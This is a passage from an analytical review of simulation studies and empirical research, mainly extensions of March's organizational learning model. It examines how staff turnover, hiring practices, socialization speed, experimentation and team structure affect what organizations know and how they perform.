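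Rodan's results can't settle the matter, because Rodan worked with March's program. Chanda argues that people who check a simulation by reading its program tend to accept whatever is in it. They take extra steps to be implementation details, and they read ambiguous sentences in the article the way the programmer did. Someone who writes a new program from the article alone will notice if the graphs don't match, and will have to go back to the text to find out why. By that standard, Rodan's runs show what March's design does over a longer period and at more finely spaced turnover rates, but they may have inherited some of the program's undocumented features.

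Chanda concludes from this that journals need not require authors to publish their programs. But the replication of March's model better supports the position Chanda and Miller had taken in their 2019 paper. They called publishing the program necessary but not sufficient, and recommended rebuilding the model from the text, then using the original program to explain any differences. In the replication, the mismatched graphs showed that something was wrong, but March's own program was needed to identify the problem.

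March's finding about turnover has the strongest independent support when the world is changing. Bray and Prietula wrote a separate program and found, as March did, that turnover kept knowledge from decaying. Jo derived the same pattern from equations and checked it against simulations. Chanda and colleagues, who built their program from March's article alone, found that under long exposure to a changing world, no mix of fast and slow learners did markedly better than acting at random. They did not test turnover, but their result supports March's view that an organization without turnover cannot keep up by adjusting its learning rates.

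There is less evidence about turnover in a stable world. Rodan's gain is small and comes from a program that shares its origins with March's. Jo's version is independent, but its gain is tiny after two periods and enormous in the long run, for reasons peculiar to an organizational code that never makes a mistake. It is reasonable to believe that some turnover helps a fast-socializing organization even when reality is fixed, but the size of the benefit is much harder to determine.

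The scale of March's graphs is also unclear. March defines knowledge as the proportion of reality that the code or the members represent correctly, but his plot of the changing world appears to use Rodan's scale, on which random guessing scores 0. His remark that the original members have "on average, no knowledge" fits that scale too. If neither code has blank beliefs, a gap of 0.10 between two curves on Rodan's scale means that one code represents five percentage points more of reality correctly than the other, whereas under March's definition it would mean ten. If March drew his turnover curves on Rodan's scale, the gain from moderate turnover is half as large as it looks.

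### What a period stands for

The turnover rates in these models are per period, and a period is one round of learning and replacement. March never says how long a round takes, and nothing in the model depends on it. At Rodan's best rate of 1 percent, the share of original members who have left after a year is 1 percent if a period is a year, about 4 percent if it is a quarter, 11 percent if it is a month, and 41 percent if it is a week.

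The same organization can have different rates depending on how long a period is. Suppose p1 is 0.5 and p3 is 0.01, and we count two periods as one. A member now has two chances per period to adopt the code's belief, so p1 becomes 0.75, and two chances to leave, so p3 becomes about 0.02. The turnover rate doubles, although members leave no sooner. The code learning rate and the turbulence rate would need adjusting in the same way.

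Rodan's result is easier to apply to real organizations as a ratio of how long members stay to how long they take to adopt the organization's beliefs than as a turnover percentage. At Rodan's best turnover rate of 1 percent per period and that paper's default socialization rate of 0.5, a member takes an average of two periods to adopt a belief of the code's that differs from their own, and stays for an average of a hundred periods, which is fifty times as long. If adopting a belief takes three months in a real organization, the corresponding stay is more than twelve years. If it takes two weeks, the stay is just under two years. A manager who knows that 15 percent of the staff leave each year therefore can't tell whether that is above or below Rodan's best rate without knowing how quickly new people adopt their colleagues' beliefs.

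## Which newcomers help, and how an organization recognizes them

Every newcomer in March's simulation arrives with random beliefs, and the code learns only from members who actually know more than it does. Real organizations choose their recruits, often because those recruits agree with the existing staff, and can only estimate who knows best. Either difference can remove much of the benefit of turnover.

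### Recruits who all learned from one source

March noted that the benefit of turnover depends on how an organization selects its recruits. Recruits who already share the code's beliefs cannot correct them, and March wrote that hiring people closer to the code would "significantly reduce the efficiency of turnover as a source of exploration".

Recruits also need to differ from one another. Suppose the code is wrong on some point and five recruits each have a 1/3 chance of being right about it. If their beliefs are independent, the probability that at least one of them is right is 1 − (2/3)^5 = 0.87. If all five took their belief from the same teacher or textbook, they are either all right or all wrong, so the probability is only 0.33, even though the average recruit knows just as much.

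Most real recruits fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each one copies the common source with some fixed probability and otherwise forms an independent belief, and that the source itself has a 1/3 chance of being right. The chance that at least one recruit is right is then:

| Chance of copying the source | 5 recruits | 10 recruits | 50 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
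| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In an organization of fifty with 10 percent turnover, fifty recruits arrive in about ten periods. Even if they copy the source nine times out of ten, one of them will probably bring the correct belief, but if they copy it every time, waiting doesn't help. Jo's long-run result, in which a small, steady flow of newcomers eventually corrects a wrong code, therefore holds only if recruits are at least a little independent.

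Recruits who agree with one another also have more influence on the code, because the code is more likely to change when the majority against it is large. This helps if their common source was right, but the code is just as likely to adopt errors they share.

### Hiring people who resemble the staff

Researchers tested March's caveat in a 2012 extension of his model, in which a committee chooses each replacement. The committee has three or seven members, drawn at random, who prefer candidates whose beliefs are close to their own. The candidates still have random beliefs.

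The researchers compared three hiring methods in a changing world. In the least selective, the committee considers candidates one at a time and hires the first to win a majority. In a more careful version, it then looks back over the last ten candidates and hires the one whose beliefs are closest to its own. In the most selective, it hires the closest match from a pool of one hundred. The researchers tried each method in organizations that learned slowly, moderately and quickly, running each combination 200 times.

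All three methods left the code with less knowledge than random hiring did. Choosing from a hundred candidates did the most harm, and the largest losses in average performance were about 5 percent. A loss of that size is more serious than it seems, because random guessing would already make the code right half the time. If the code would otherwise be right on 65 percent of points, a 5 percent loss lowers that figure by about three percentage points, or about a fifth of the code's advantage over guessing.

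Fast socialization also made hiring harder. Committees whose members had all learned the same code rejected far more applicants than committees with varied beliefs. The researchers had to add a growing pressure to hire, because without it committees in organizations with moderate or fast learning went through tens of thousands of candidates for a single post.

A rough calculation, not part of the 2012 study, helps explain why the damage was limited. Suppose the committee's beliefs match the code's exactly. A random candidate contradicts the code on about 10 of the 30 points, and the closest of a hundred random candidates, whom the committee would choose, still contradicts it on about 4. If the code is right on 24 points, a random newcomer has about a 4 percent chance of outscoring it after one round of fast socialization, and the committee's choice has about a 2.5 percent chance. The fast-socializing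 organization therefore loses roughly two-fifths of its useful newcomers by selecting for similarity.

An organization that socializes its members slowly loses much less. After ten periods, either kind of newcomer has about a 0.4 percent chance of outscoring the same code. The similar newcomer has fewer correct beliefs that the code lacks, but less to learn before catching up with it. March's caveat applies mainly to organizations that socialize members quickly, which are also the ones that benefit from turnover in his simulation.

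Hiring for similarity could easily do more damage in a real organization than in the simulation. Simulated candidates' beliefs are random, so even the closest of a hundred disagrees with the code on something. A real applicant may have trained with the organization's staff, read its publications and learned which opinions interviewers like. If the pool contains people who agree with the code on everything, a committee that looks for similarity can find them.

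A committee may still be better than a single interviewer. *Designing Committees for Mitigating Biases* (Feldman, Mansour and colleagues) proposes a voting model in which an organization chooses a committee of experts to reduce its members' preference for people like themselves. The 2012 simulation instead drew committee members from the staff at random, and when everyone had learned the same code, seven members were not much more varied than three. Adding people to a committee therefore helps little unless they disagree about what makes a good candidate.

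### Recruits whose errors lean the same way

Random recruits are wrong as often as they are right, so their errors tend to cancel out in a vote, but the errors of people who share a popular misconception do not. Chanda and colleagues put errors into 15 percent of each founding member's beliefs. This change made fast socialization better than slow, but it also lowered the code's final knowledge from over 70 percent to under 40 percent, averaged over 10,000 runs.

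The problem starts in the first vote, when nearly all fifty members can influence the blank code. On a typical point, about 14 members are right, 22 are wrong and the rest have no opinion. A lead of seven or eight votes for the false answer usually decides the point, so the code starts with 84 percent of its points wrong.

Members start learning from this very bad code. The fast learners drop from 28 percent right to about 10 percent within two rounds. The slow learners lose their knowledge gradually, so for a while they hold most of the correct beliefs left in the organization. The code can recover only by learning from the slow learners before they too absorb its errors.

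The recovery goes better when most members learn fast. In the runs by Chanda and colleagues, the fast learners in such organizations caught up with the slow ones by about period eight, when both groups knew roughly 25 percent. When most members learned slowly, catching up took until about period thirty, and by then the slow learners had fallen to 15 percent. Once the fast learners have caught up, their correct beliefs are largely the same as the code's. Those with many errors no longer outscore the code, so it stops adopting their errors.

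A code with so many bad pupils improves faster, probably because the fast learners soon become near-copies of the code and drop out of the superior group. A handful of slow learners then determine which beliefs the code adopts. Their beliefs also lean the wrong way, but a group of six with a slight lean will often have a correct majority by luck, while a group of forty-four with the same lean rarely will.

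The same reasoning may explain why less error was enough to make fast socialization the better policy when Chanda and colleagues added members to the organization or increased the number of things to be right about. The pattern also held when up to 2 percent of reality changed per period. At higher rates of change, the two policies did about equally badly. When the researchers instead replaced some starting beliefs with correct ones, the code learned more and slow socialization kept its advantage.

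These experiments varied the quality of the founders and had no turnover, so any lesson about recruits is an inference. A moderate lean probably does less harm among recruits to an organization with a good code than among founders. If each recruit is right on 28 percent of points instead of 33 percent, the chance that at least one of five independent recruits is right where the code is wrong falls only from 0.87 to 0.81. A good code is also much less likely than a blank one to pick up false beliefs, because it learns only from the few members who outscore it.

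The inference is less reassuring if recruits all make the same mistakes. Chanda and colleagues gave different members extra errors on different points, so someone was usually still right about each point. If a whole generation of recruits is wrong about the same four or five points, hiring more of them will not correct the code on those points.

### How the code knows whom to learn from

The 0.87 figure for five independent recruits is the chance that at least one of them holds the correct belief, but the organization still has to find out which one. If the five vote, with blank beliefs counted as abstentions, the correct belief wins a majority only 40 percent of the time, barely more than the 33 percent for recruits who share a single source. Most of the value of varied recruits is lost unless the organization can tell which recruits are better informed.

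March's model always identifies the superior group, the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's, because the program scores every member against a reality that nobody in the organization observes. Rodan studied what happens when an organization chooses this group in other ways.

One alternative is to promote by seniority. In these runs, some promotions went to members with longer than average service, regardless of what they knew. In a stable world, knowledge declined only slightly as more promotions were based on seniority, but the organization learned nothing when all of them were. In a changing world, each increase in the use of seniority reduced knowledge further.

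Length of service works fairly well as a sign of knowledge in a stable world, because people who have been there longer have learned more of a reasonably good code. In a changing world, they may have learned beliefs that are no longer true. Rodan also ran many simulations with randomly chosen settings and estimated the effect of each setting. Relying more on seniority to choose the superior group raised the group's average knowledge but made its members' beliefs more alike. Most of what senior members know is already in the code.

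The complete failure under pure seniority may result partly from how the rule is defined. Members qualify only if they have served longer than average, so if membership is fixed and everyone joined at the start, nobody ever qualifies. The results for a mixture of seniority and performance are more informative, and such a mixture is closer to ordinary practice. Rodan cites a 1985 survey by Mills in which almost three-quarters of managers considered length of service in promotion decisions. A quarter felt obliged to promote by seniority, and half of those said they had passed over someone with more potential.

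A long record of success was also a poor guide. Knowledge fell when Rodan gave past scores more weight in choosing the superior group. The effect was mild at first in a stable world and stronger the faster the world changed. When past scores counted as much as present ones, the organization learned nothing even in a stable world. Members who had been right in the past kept their influence after their knowledge was out of date.

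This finding is hard to apply directly, because scores in the simulation don't depend on luck. One period's score measures exactly how much a member knows now, so earlier scores can only mislead. A real person's latest project may have succeeded by accident, and a longer record helps to separate skill from chance. Rodan acknowledges that managers who rely on recent performance must promote people based on what looks like too little information. Relying on it could also mean frequent demotions, which carry no penalty in the model but would trouble many people.

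Rodan also varied the score that members needed to influence the code. The best threshold was just below the code's own score in a stable world and slightly above it in a changing one. In the changing world, letting members who only matched the code's score influence it caused learning to collapse suddenly, which Rodan had not expected.

March's voting rule may explain why ties are so harmful. Suppose reality has changed, and 49 members share the code's outdated belief while one member has the correct belief and a higher total score. If the superior group admits only people who beat the code, that member is alone in it and can change the code. If it also admits people who tie with the code, the other 49 can join and outvote that member.

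Rodan concludes that it is better to be too strict than too lax. A strict standard keeps out bad advice, but it may also exclude almost all newcomers when the organization's code is already good. If the fast-socializing organization whose code is right on 24 points requires a lead of two points instead of one, the share of newcomers who qualify after one round of socialization falls from about 4 percent to about 0.3 percent.

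Reputations can also outlast the knowledge that earned them. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Effects of sticky reputation in organizational learning*, Alabyan (2025) changed March's model so that members learn from one another as well as from the code. At a chosen moment, the best performers become "experts", and they keep this status even if they turn out to be wrong. Members who consult an expert adopt the expert's belief with probability 0.7, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 when they consult anyone else.

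In a stable world, naming experts helped, and an organization of fifty members did better with five experts than with twenty-five. Alabyan then named the experts in period 10 and changed part of reality in period 15. Knowledge dropped sharply and recovered slowly and incompletely. Choosing new experts after the change improved the recovery in every case. It helped most in periods 30 and 35, and less in periods 20 and 40. Alabyan attributes the smaller benefit in period 20 to the organization not having settled down after the shock.

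The comparison between keeping the old experts and choosing new ones suggests that outdated reputations slow recovery. They probably don't fully explain why recovery was incomplete, since an organization with fixed membership has trouble adapting to change even when nobody has a special reputation. The thesis leaves out turnover, so it doesn't show whether newcomers would weaken the old experts' influence or learn from them. The code in Alabyan's model still learns from members selected by their current scores, so the outdated reputations affect only whom the members believe.

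### Whether imperfect recognition is good enough

A skeptic can object that if an organization is bad at recognizing knowledge, variety among newcomers adds mostly errors. Suppose the code is right on 24 of 30 points. An untaught newcomer contradicts it on about ten and, on average, is wrong on eight of them. A code that copied newcomers at random would therefore pick up four errors for every correction. This ratio gets worse as the code improves.

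At least in theory, organizations sometimes evaluate people this badly. *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation* (2025) simulates forced ranking, in which managers must sort their staff into a fixed order of merit. It concludes that the results are indistinguishable from random allocation, and that organizations keep using forced ranking because it satisfies demands for a process that people can point to. The simulation is unrelated to March's model, but it describes the kind of evaluation that would make newcomers' variety useless or harmful.

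An organization doesn't have to recognize superior newcomers perfectly to learn from them. In the fast-socializing organization, one round after some newcomers have arrived, copying one of the 4 percent who outscore the code adds about 1.1 correct points on average, and copying one of the others loses about 0.7. The code therefore gains on balance if somewhat more than a third of the people it copies are superior. Most of its choices can be wrong, but it has to pick superior newcomers about nine times as often as random selection would.

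This estimate assumes that the code copies everything on which the chosen newcomer contradicts it, and that the organization's mistakes fall on newcomers at random. Often they will not, because an organization that cannot observe reality may judge people by how far they agree with what it already believes. In the four-point example, reality is + − + + and the code is + + + −. The newcomer E, having learned point 3 from the code, believes + − + − and is right on three points. A loyal member who believes exactly what the code says is right on two. An organization that compared both with the code would find one mistake in E's beliefs and none in the loyal member's.

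An organization that favors loyal members in this way picks up no noise, but it also learns nothing, because the people it listens to offer no corrections. Hiring for similarity has the same effect earlier, by turning away people who might have disagreed. The skeptic's worry about noise applies more to organizations that are impressed by novelty or confidence and adopt new ideas without a good way to check them.

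The simulations partly support both sides. Rodan's stable-world results support the view that partial recognition is enough, since an organization could use seniority for many of its promotions and lose little. In a changing world, poor recognition did more harm, and learning collapsed when the superior group admitted members who were only as accurate as the code. The skeptic can also cite Chanda and colleagues' finding that slow socialization has no advantage when the code learns from everyone alike.

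There is less evidence about what happens when an organization tries to find the best-informed people and sometimes picks the wrong ones. Tests of seniority, long records and old reputations mostly show what happens when newcomers go unheard, because all three favor people whose beliefs are established. The software for the 2012 hiring study was designed to allow mistaken perceptions, but the study left that experiment for later.

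These simulations don't show how such errors would change the best rate of turnover. Rodan's best rates come from runs with no errors in the code's assessment of what members knew. With such errors, each newcomer would bring a smaller expected gain but lower the members' average knowledge just as much, so the best rate would presumably be lower.

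## What is lost when people leave, and other ways to keep beliefs varied

In March's simulation, the code keeps everything it has learned when a member leaves, so turnover does little harm. An organization that keeps much of its knowledge in people's heads, or in their habits of working together, stands to lose more when they leave.

### Knowledge that the code cannot hold

Tacit knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which results look suspicious, passes only by direct contact and cannot be written into the code. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) made some of the model's points tacit. It also placed the members in a space, so that each has near and distant colleagues, and let them learn directly from one another.

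*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts* (Walker, 2018), a master's thesis at Michigan State University, describes how that model works. Half of the points are tacit, and the code stays blank on them. On the other half, the code updates only from time to time. Members learn what they can from each update, then ignore the code and learn from their neighbors until the next one. Those who find nothing more to learn nearby can search the whole organization.

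Distant search spreads knowledge quickly, but like fast socialization, it also makes beliefs more alike. When members could search without restriction, they no longer needed the code. A good code can also make distant search unnecessary because it carries knowledge between people who never meet, but people still need contact to share tacit knowledge.

Calantone and colleagues included turnover as well, and a small calculation (not theirs) shows why tacit points should make it more expensive. Suppose one member has a piece of tacit knowledge. In each period, the member has a chance r of teaching it to a colleague and then a chance p3 of leaving. The chance of teaching at least one person before leaving is

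r / (r + p3 − r·p3).

This is Jo's formula for the survival of a lone correct belief, except that the belief is lost when the member leaves rather than when the member is converted. If r is 0.1, the member has a 92 percent chance of passing on the knowledge when turnover is 1 percent per period, but a 53 percent chance when it is 10 percent.

The pupils leave too, so the knowledge can last only if each holder teaches, on average, more than one other person before leaving. With 10 percent turnover and r = 0.1, holders stay for ten periods and teach one person on average, so the knowledge will eventually die out by chance. Knowledge that can be written down needs to reach the code only once.

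March's representation of beliefs understates this loss. Each point has two possible answers, and a third of newcomers arrive with the right one by luck, so a team that loses a correct belief soon regains it from one of them. Real newcomers rarely have a skill that nobody has taught them.

### When members learn from their own experience

Carley (1992), in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, built a different kind of model, in which the organization's memory consists largely of its people. The organization faces a stream of similar but never identical problems. Each problem is too complex for one person to have or understand all the information, so several people contribute to every decision, each relying on their own past experience.

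Carley found that teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but that high turnover hurt hierarchies less, particularly when the task could not be broken into separate parts. A team's advantage therefore depends partly on its members staying.

Carley's explanation is institutionalized memory, which includes the advisory relationships between people as well as what each person remembers. Perhaps a hierarchy copes better with turnover because the manager above an empty post stays and still knows how much weight to give advice from below. In a team, the people who combine the advice also supply it.

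Newcomers in March's model can be useful because they hold different beliefs, but in Carley's model, someone who has not yet seen the organization's problems presumably has little to draw on. Carley's results also concern how well a group makes decisions as its members change, whereas March's turnover curves show only the accuracy of the code. An organization that leaves its work to whoever holds the post is closer to Carley's model, even if it also has a detailed manual.

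Neither result includes the ordinary drawbacks of replacing people. Walker cites a 1980 review by Staw that lists recruitment, training, disruption of the work and demoralization among those who remain. These drawbacks and the loss of tacit knowledge are reasons to ask whether an organization can get varied beliefs in some other way.

### Experiments by existing members

Members can supply new beliefs without anyone leaving if they sometimes change their beliefs at random. Rodan let members redraw individual beliefs in this way. A new belief reaches the code only if the member who holds it joins the superior group.

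Rodan compared three rules for what members could experiment on. The first allowed experiments on anything. The second allowed them only on points where the code was blank, as in an organization that welcomes new ideas except where it already has a policy. The third allowed them only on points where the members themselves had no opinion.

The unrestricted policy worked best by a wide margin. Both restrictions soon leave almost nothing to experiment on, because the code and the members who learn from it fill in their blanks early. In a stable world with fast socialization, members who experimented whenever the code allowed it could do so in only about one of every 150 attempts. In a changing world, only unrestricted experiments sustained learning. The restricted policies reached at most about 0.12 on Rodan's scale, or 56 percent of points right if no blanks remain, and with fast socialization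 they achieved nothing.

The sensible-sounding restrictions protect false beliefs that everyone shares. Rodan suggests that organizations might ask people to systematically rediscover what they think they already know.

Experiments also produce useful disagreement with less loss of knowledge than newcomers do, at least in the simulation. Suppose a member shares all the beliefs of a code that is right on 24 of 30 points. Redrawing one of the member's beliefs at random leaves it unchanged half the time, turns it from right to wrong 40 percent of the time, and turns it from wrong to right 10 percent of the time. On average the member loses 0.3 of a correct belief, and one time in ten the member outscores the code. A newcomer who replaces this member arrives with 14 fewer correct beliefs, and after one round of fast socialization has only about a 4 percent chance of outscoring the code. The experimenter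 does better because they keep the other 29 beliefs.

Rodan's statistical estimates, from runs with randomly chosen settings, are consistent with this. Unrestricted experimentation added 1.9 units of variety for each unit by which it directly lowered members' average knowledge, and turnover added 1.2. Experiments restricted to points on which a member had no opinion added the most, 2.3, but were much less effective, since variety helps little if none of it concerns the points on which the organization is wrong.

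Too many experiments destroy knowledge faster than the code can collect it. In a stable world, knowledge rose and then fell as experimentation increased. (In a changing world it had two peaks, which Rodan could not explain and thought might be an artifact.)

Experiments probably have greater downsides in real life than in the simulation. Walker points out that a failed experiment in these models spoils only one belief of one person, and that whole teams never change course together. Real experiments take time and money, and some do irreversible harm. Experimenters also have little to gain personally. The member in the example is four times as likely to lose a correct belief as to gain one, so an organization that judges people by their latest results will discourage the experiments it needs.

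### Separate groups

An organization can also preserve variety by limiting who learns from whom. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling 2006, an early version of an article published in 2010) removes the code from March's model and puts the members in groups of seven. On each point, a member adopts the majority view of the contacts who are performing better with probability 0.3.

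The researchers also made the problem harder by grouping reality's 100 points into bundles of five. A member scores on a bundle only if all five of their beliefs about it are right.

They then replaced some of the links inside groups with random links between groups. The organization learned most in the long run when about 10 percent of links crossed group boundaries, although a fairly broad range around that worked nearly as well. With more cross-links, it learned faster but ended up knowing less. When every member was linked to every other, average performance was only about 37 out of 100.

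Completely isolated groups ended up close to zero. A random member has a 1 in 243 chance of being right on all five points of a given bundle, so in about 56 percent of groups of seven, nobody starts with even one complete bundle. Everyone in those groups scores zero and has nobody to learn from. Such a group may hold many correct beliefs but has no way to tell which they are. Semi-isolated organizations, whose groups have some links, end up with a better result than fully mixed ones but learn more slowly.

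Walker found much the same pattern without the bundles, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on them. Linking isolated groups made a large difference (an effect size of 5.5), while moving from loose to tight links reduced knowledge only slightly (an effect size of 0.5). This measure averages knowledge over the whole run, so slow learning lowers the scores of the loosely linked groups. For an organization, having too many links seems safer than having none.

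The benefit of separate groups also depends on how people learn. Walker notes that if members copy only their best-performing contact instead of a majority, the result tends to reverse, and very low and very high levels of connection do best. When Walker added a common code that updated every period, loosely and tightly linked groups no longer differed significantly. Separate teams therefore don't preserve much variety if they all follow the same frequently revised manual.

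### Forgetting

A member who forgets a belief has no opinion on that point until they learn a new one. Forgetting slows the spread of agreement, and several researchers have asked whether this can make it useful.

Blaschke and Schoeneborn added forgetting to March's model in 2006. *How to Manage Individual Forgetting* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that members in that version forget only beliefs that differ from the code. Chanda and colleagues summarize the finding by calling forgetting a source of "dynamic instability". Forgetting of this kind is poorly suited to preserving dissent, because members can lose the beliefs from which the code could learn.

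Miller and Martignoni (2016) let members learn from one another and forget any belief, whether or not it agrees with the code. Learning between members normally makes their beliefs more alike, but in this model a higher learning rate often increased variety. This may be because members who have forgotten a belief are all equally blank on it, while learning fills the blank with whatever each member's contacts believe.

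Yan and colleagues also used this indiscriminate kind of forgetting, in an organization of 100 members. When members learned from the code, a little forgetting improved the code's knowledge and more forgetting reduced it, while the members' average knowledge only declined. When members learned only from one another, forgetting reduced their knowledge unless they copied their best-informed neighbor at a rate above 0.9, in which case it helped. Forgetting, like turnover, can therefore benefit the code of a fast-learning organization at the members' expense, but with forgetting nobody brings in anything new.

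### Turnover and experimentation side by side

Walker tested several of these sources of variety in one model and concluded that experimentation is preferable to turnover. In the relevant runs, 50 members in teams of five held beliefs on 30 points and learned from one another, without a code, for 100 periods. Members either never experimented or had a 1 percent chance of changing each belief in each period. Turnover was either zero or 10 percent.

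Experimentation was most useful where members learned quickly from colleagues. The table gives the lowest value of this learning rate at which experimentation significantly raised members' average knowledge, both when reality is fixed and when it changes at March's rate of 2 percent.

| Reality | Links between teams | No turnover | 10% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fixed | 5% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
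| Fixed | 20% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Changing | None | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Changing | 5% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Changing | 20% | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The threshold is higher with turnover in every row. Newcomers supply some of the variety that experiments would add, so experiments become worthwhile only when fast learning destroys that variety quickly.

These runs do not show that experimentation is better than the right amount of turnover. Ten percent turnover replaces a tenth of all beliefs each period and changes about 6.7 percent of all beliefs, while the experiments change only 1 percent. Rodan's best turnover rate in a stable world was about 1 percent, a rate Walker did not try. Walker also measured members' average knowledge, a measure that puts turnover at a disadvantage.

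A fairer comparison would hold the amount of disagreement constant. In March's model with a socialization rate of 0.9, 10 percent turnover leaves about 3.7 percent of members disagreeing with the code on each point. Members who never left could produce the same disagreement by experimenting, reversing about 3.3 percent of their beliefs each period. If the code is right on 80 percent of points, turnover lowers members' average knowledge by about 5 percentage points and experimentation lowers it by about 2. Experimentation still looks better on this rough estimate, and the tacit knowledge lost when members leave would widen the gap.

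In *Knowledge Creation in Organizations*, Blaschke simulated organizations with different mixes of long-serving and recent members and recommended turnover as the main tool for managing that mix. This doesn't really contradict Walker's conclusion, because turnover may be the best way to change how long members have served without being the best way to vary what they believe.

### Whether an organization needs turnover

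Slower socialization, separate groups, forgetting, and a mix of fast and slow learners all delay agreement, but none of them can bring back a belief that every member has given up. Fang and colleagues say that an organization in their model cannot recover its diversity once it has lost it.

Slow socialization delays members' conversion but does not prevent it. After 20 periods, an organization with slow socialization and no turnover still has about the same share of unconverted members as one with fast socialization and 10 percent turnover. After 100 periods, the share has fallen below 3 in 100,000 in the slow organization but is still about 11 percent in the fast one.

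In a stable world, an organization may only need to slow socialization, so it makes sense to try that before replacing anybody. Varied beliefs help mainly until the code has learned what the founding members knew, and Rodan found that turnover added only a little after that. Slowing socialization need not mean hiring stubborn people. In Walker's runs with little or no experimentation, members knew more when the code was updated every ten periods than every period, probably because with more frequent updates they got the same opinions from the code and from their best-informed colleagues.

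In a changing world, an organization needs a continuing source of new beliefs, and only turnover and experimentation provide one in these models. The choice between them depends on what is lost when people leave. If most of the knowledge is in the code and members have strong reasons not to experiment, some turnover is reasonable. If the work depends on tacit skill, or on people who know how to use one another's advice, experiments by the existing members are probably the better choice.

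The simulations probably understate the value of newcomers in one respect, because simulated newcomers only guess. A real recruit may have spent ten years in another organization learning beliefs that fit together and have been tested by experience. This matters most when beliefs help only in combination, as in the model with bundles of five. An insider who is wrong on all five gains nothing by correcting one, and would have to get all five right by chance before anyone noticed an improvement. Someone who learned all five elsewhere can bring them in at once, and a visitor could do so without anyone having to leave.

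## What studies of real groups and organizations find

Researchers who study turnover in real organizations usually measure performance, whereas March measured knowledge. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Turnover changes an organization's output, such as its sales or its error rate.
- Turnover changes what the organization knows.
- Turnover changes what the organization knows because newcomers bring different beliefs.

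A hospital ward that replaces several nurses might make more mistakes for a few months while its written procedures improve. The procedures might improve only because a manager who had blocked a change has left. Turnover would then have worsened the ward's performance and increased its knowledge, but neither effect would have come from the newcomers' beliefs.

In *The indirect relationship between organizational‐level knowledge worker turnover and innovation*, Guidice, Thompson Heames and Wang (2009) argue from earlier literature, without new data, that turnover affects innovation only through what the organization learns. If so, a study that finds no link between turnover and innovation is hard to interpret, because the organization may have learned nothing from its newcomers or may have learned something and never used it.

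### Turnover and performance

Most of the evidence concerns output. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined the results of 159 studies of turnover in whole organizations or their units. In the 121 studies that measured performance, its average correlation with turnover was −0.04. At that correlation, an organization with turnover one standard deviation above average would be expected to perform 0.04 standard deviations below average, which is a drop of fewer than two places from the middle of a ranking of one hundred.

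The correlation was stronger for some kinds of performance than for others:

| Outcome | Average correlation with turnover | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| All performance | −0.04 | 121 |
| Financial performance | −0.03 | 68 |
| Efficiency | −0.11 | 20 |
| Customer satisfaction | −0.15 | 16 |
| Service quality | −0.22 | 9 |
| Innovation | −0.23 | 4 |

Hancock and colleagues think the effects of turnover are most visible in outcomes close to the work itself. A restaurant's customers notice at once when half the staff are new, but its profits take longer to change and depend on many other things.

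The figure for innovation is the hardest to reconcile with March's model, since one would expect newcomers to help with new ideas. Hancock and colleagues suggest that departures break up the working relationships on which innovation depends. But the figure comes from only four studies with a combined sample of 525. Researchers who later followed 2,259 Korean firms for six years found that high turnover could increase innovation when firms hired replacements, under favorable conditions such as strong arrangements for sharing knowledge. It is therefore unclear whether turnover generally helps or harms innovation.

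Even the small overall correlation may not be entirely an effect of turnover. It averaged −0.17 in studies that measured turnover first and performance later, as one would expect if turnover does harm. But it was −0.06 in studies that measured both at once, and indistinguishable from zero in studies that collected data repeatedly. Hancock and colleagues also found a significant negative relationship only where researchers had stated a hypothesis about turnover. They call this possibly troubling, because researchers sometimes write the hypothesis after seeing the result.

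The correlation was also stronger for turnover among managers (−0.14) than among employees who supervised nobody (−0.05). March's simulation could not have shown this difference because all fifty of its members are interchangeable.

Departures also tend to cluster. The average correlation between turnover and other personnel changes, such as transfers and dismissals, was 0.35. Hancock and colleagues interpret this as contagion, in which people who see coworkers leave become more likely to leave themselves. In March's model, members leave independently of one another, so an organization of fifty with 10 percent turnover rarely loses more than ten in one period. A real organization with the same average rate might lose nobody for a year and then lose a whole team, along with any tacit knowledge that only the team had.

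The harm from turnover also depends on how closely the work follows set procedures. In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Ton and Huckman analyzed four years of data from the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, but the researchers found no harm in stores whose managers enforced them.

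This result fits the view that turnover does little harm when the organizational code contains most of what people need to know. It doesn't show that turnover improves the code. A shop that follows its manual closely can replace a cashier easily, but the new cashier has little chance to change a manual written at head office. In March's terms, these stores socialize people quickly, and the study measured how well they exploit existing knowledge.

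### Whether some turnover is better than none

An average correlation measures only a straight-line relationship, so it could fail to show a benefit from moderate turnover. If performance rose as turnover went from very low to moderate and then fell (an inverted U), the correlation might be close to zero.

Glebbeek and Bax tested whether high and very low turnover are both harmful in *Is High Employee Turnover Really Harmful?* (2004), using data from 110 offices of a temporary employment agency. The offices did much the same work but differed widely in turnover. High turnover was clearly harmful, but the researchers could not confidently establish that very low turnover was harmful too.

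Hancock and colleagues tested whether the relationship between turnover and performance is curved, using 35 studies with a combined sample of about 31,000. For each study, they estimated how much the square of turnover added to a prediction of performance based on turnover alone. The average contribution, expressed as a correlation, was 0.004 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0004 to 0.007). They conclude that the relationship is curved and may resemble an inverted U.

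This result has the wrong sign for an inverted U. In an equation that contains turnover and its square, an inverted U needs a negative coefficient on the square, which bends the line downward at high turnover. A positive coefficient bends the line upward, so if the line is falling, additional turnover does less and less harm as the rate rises. Hancock and colleagues base their reading on how an earlier meta-analysis interpreted a similar result, but that doesn't change the shape of the curve.

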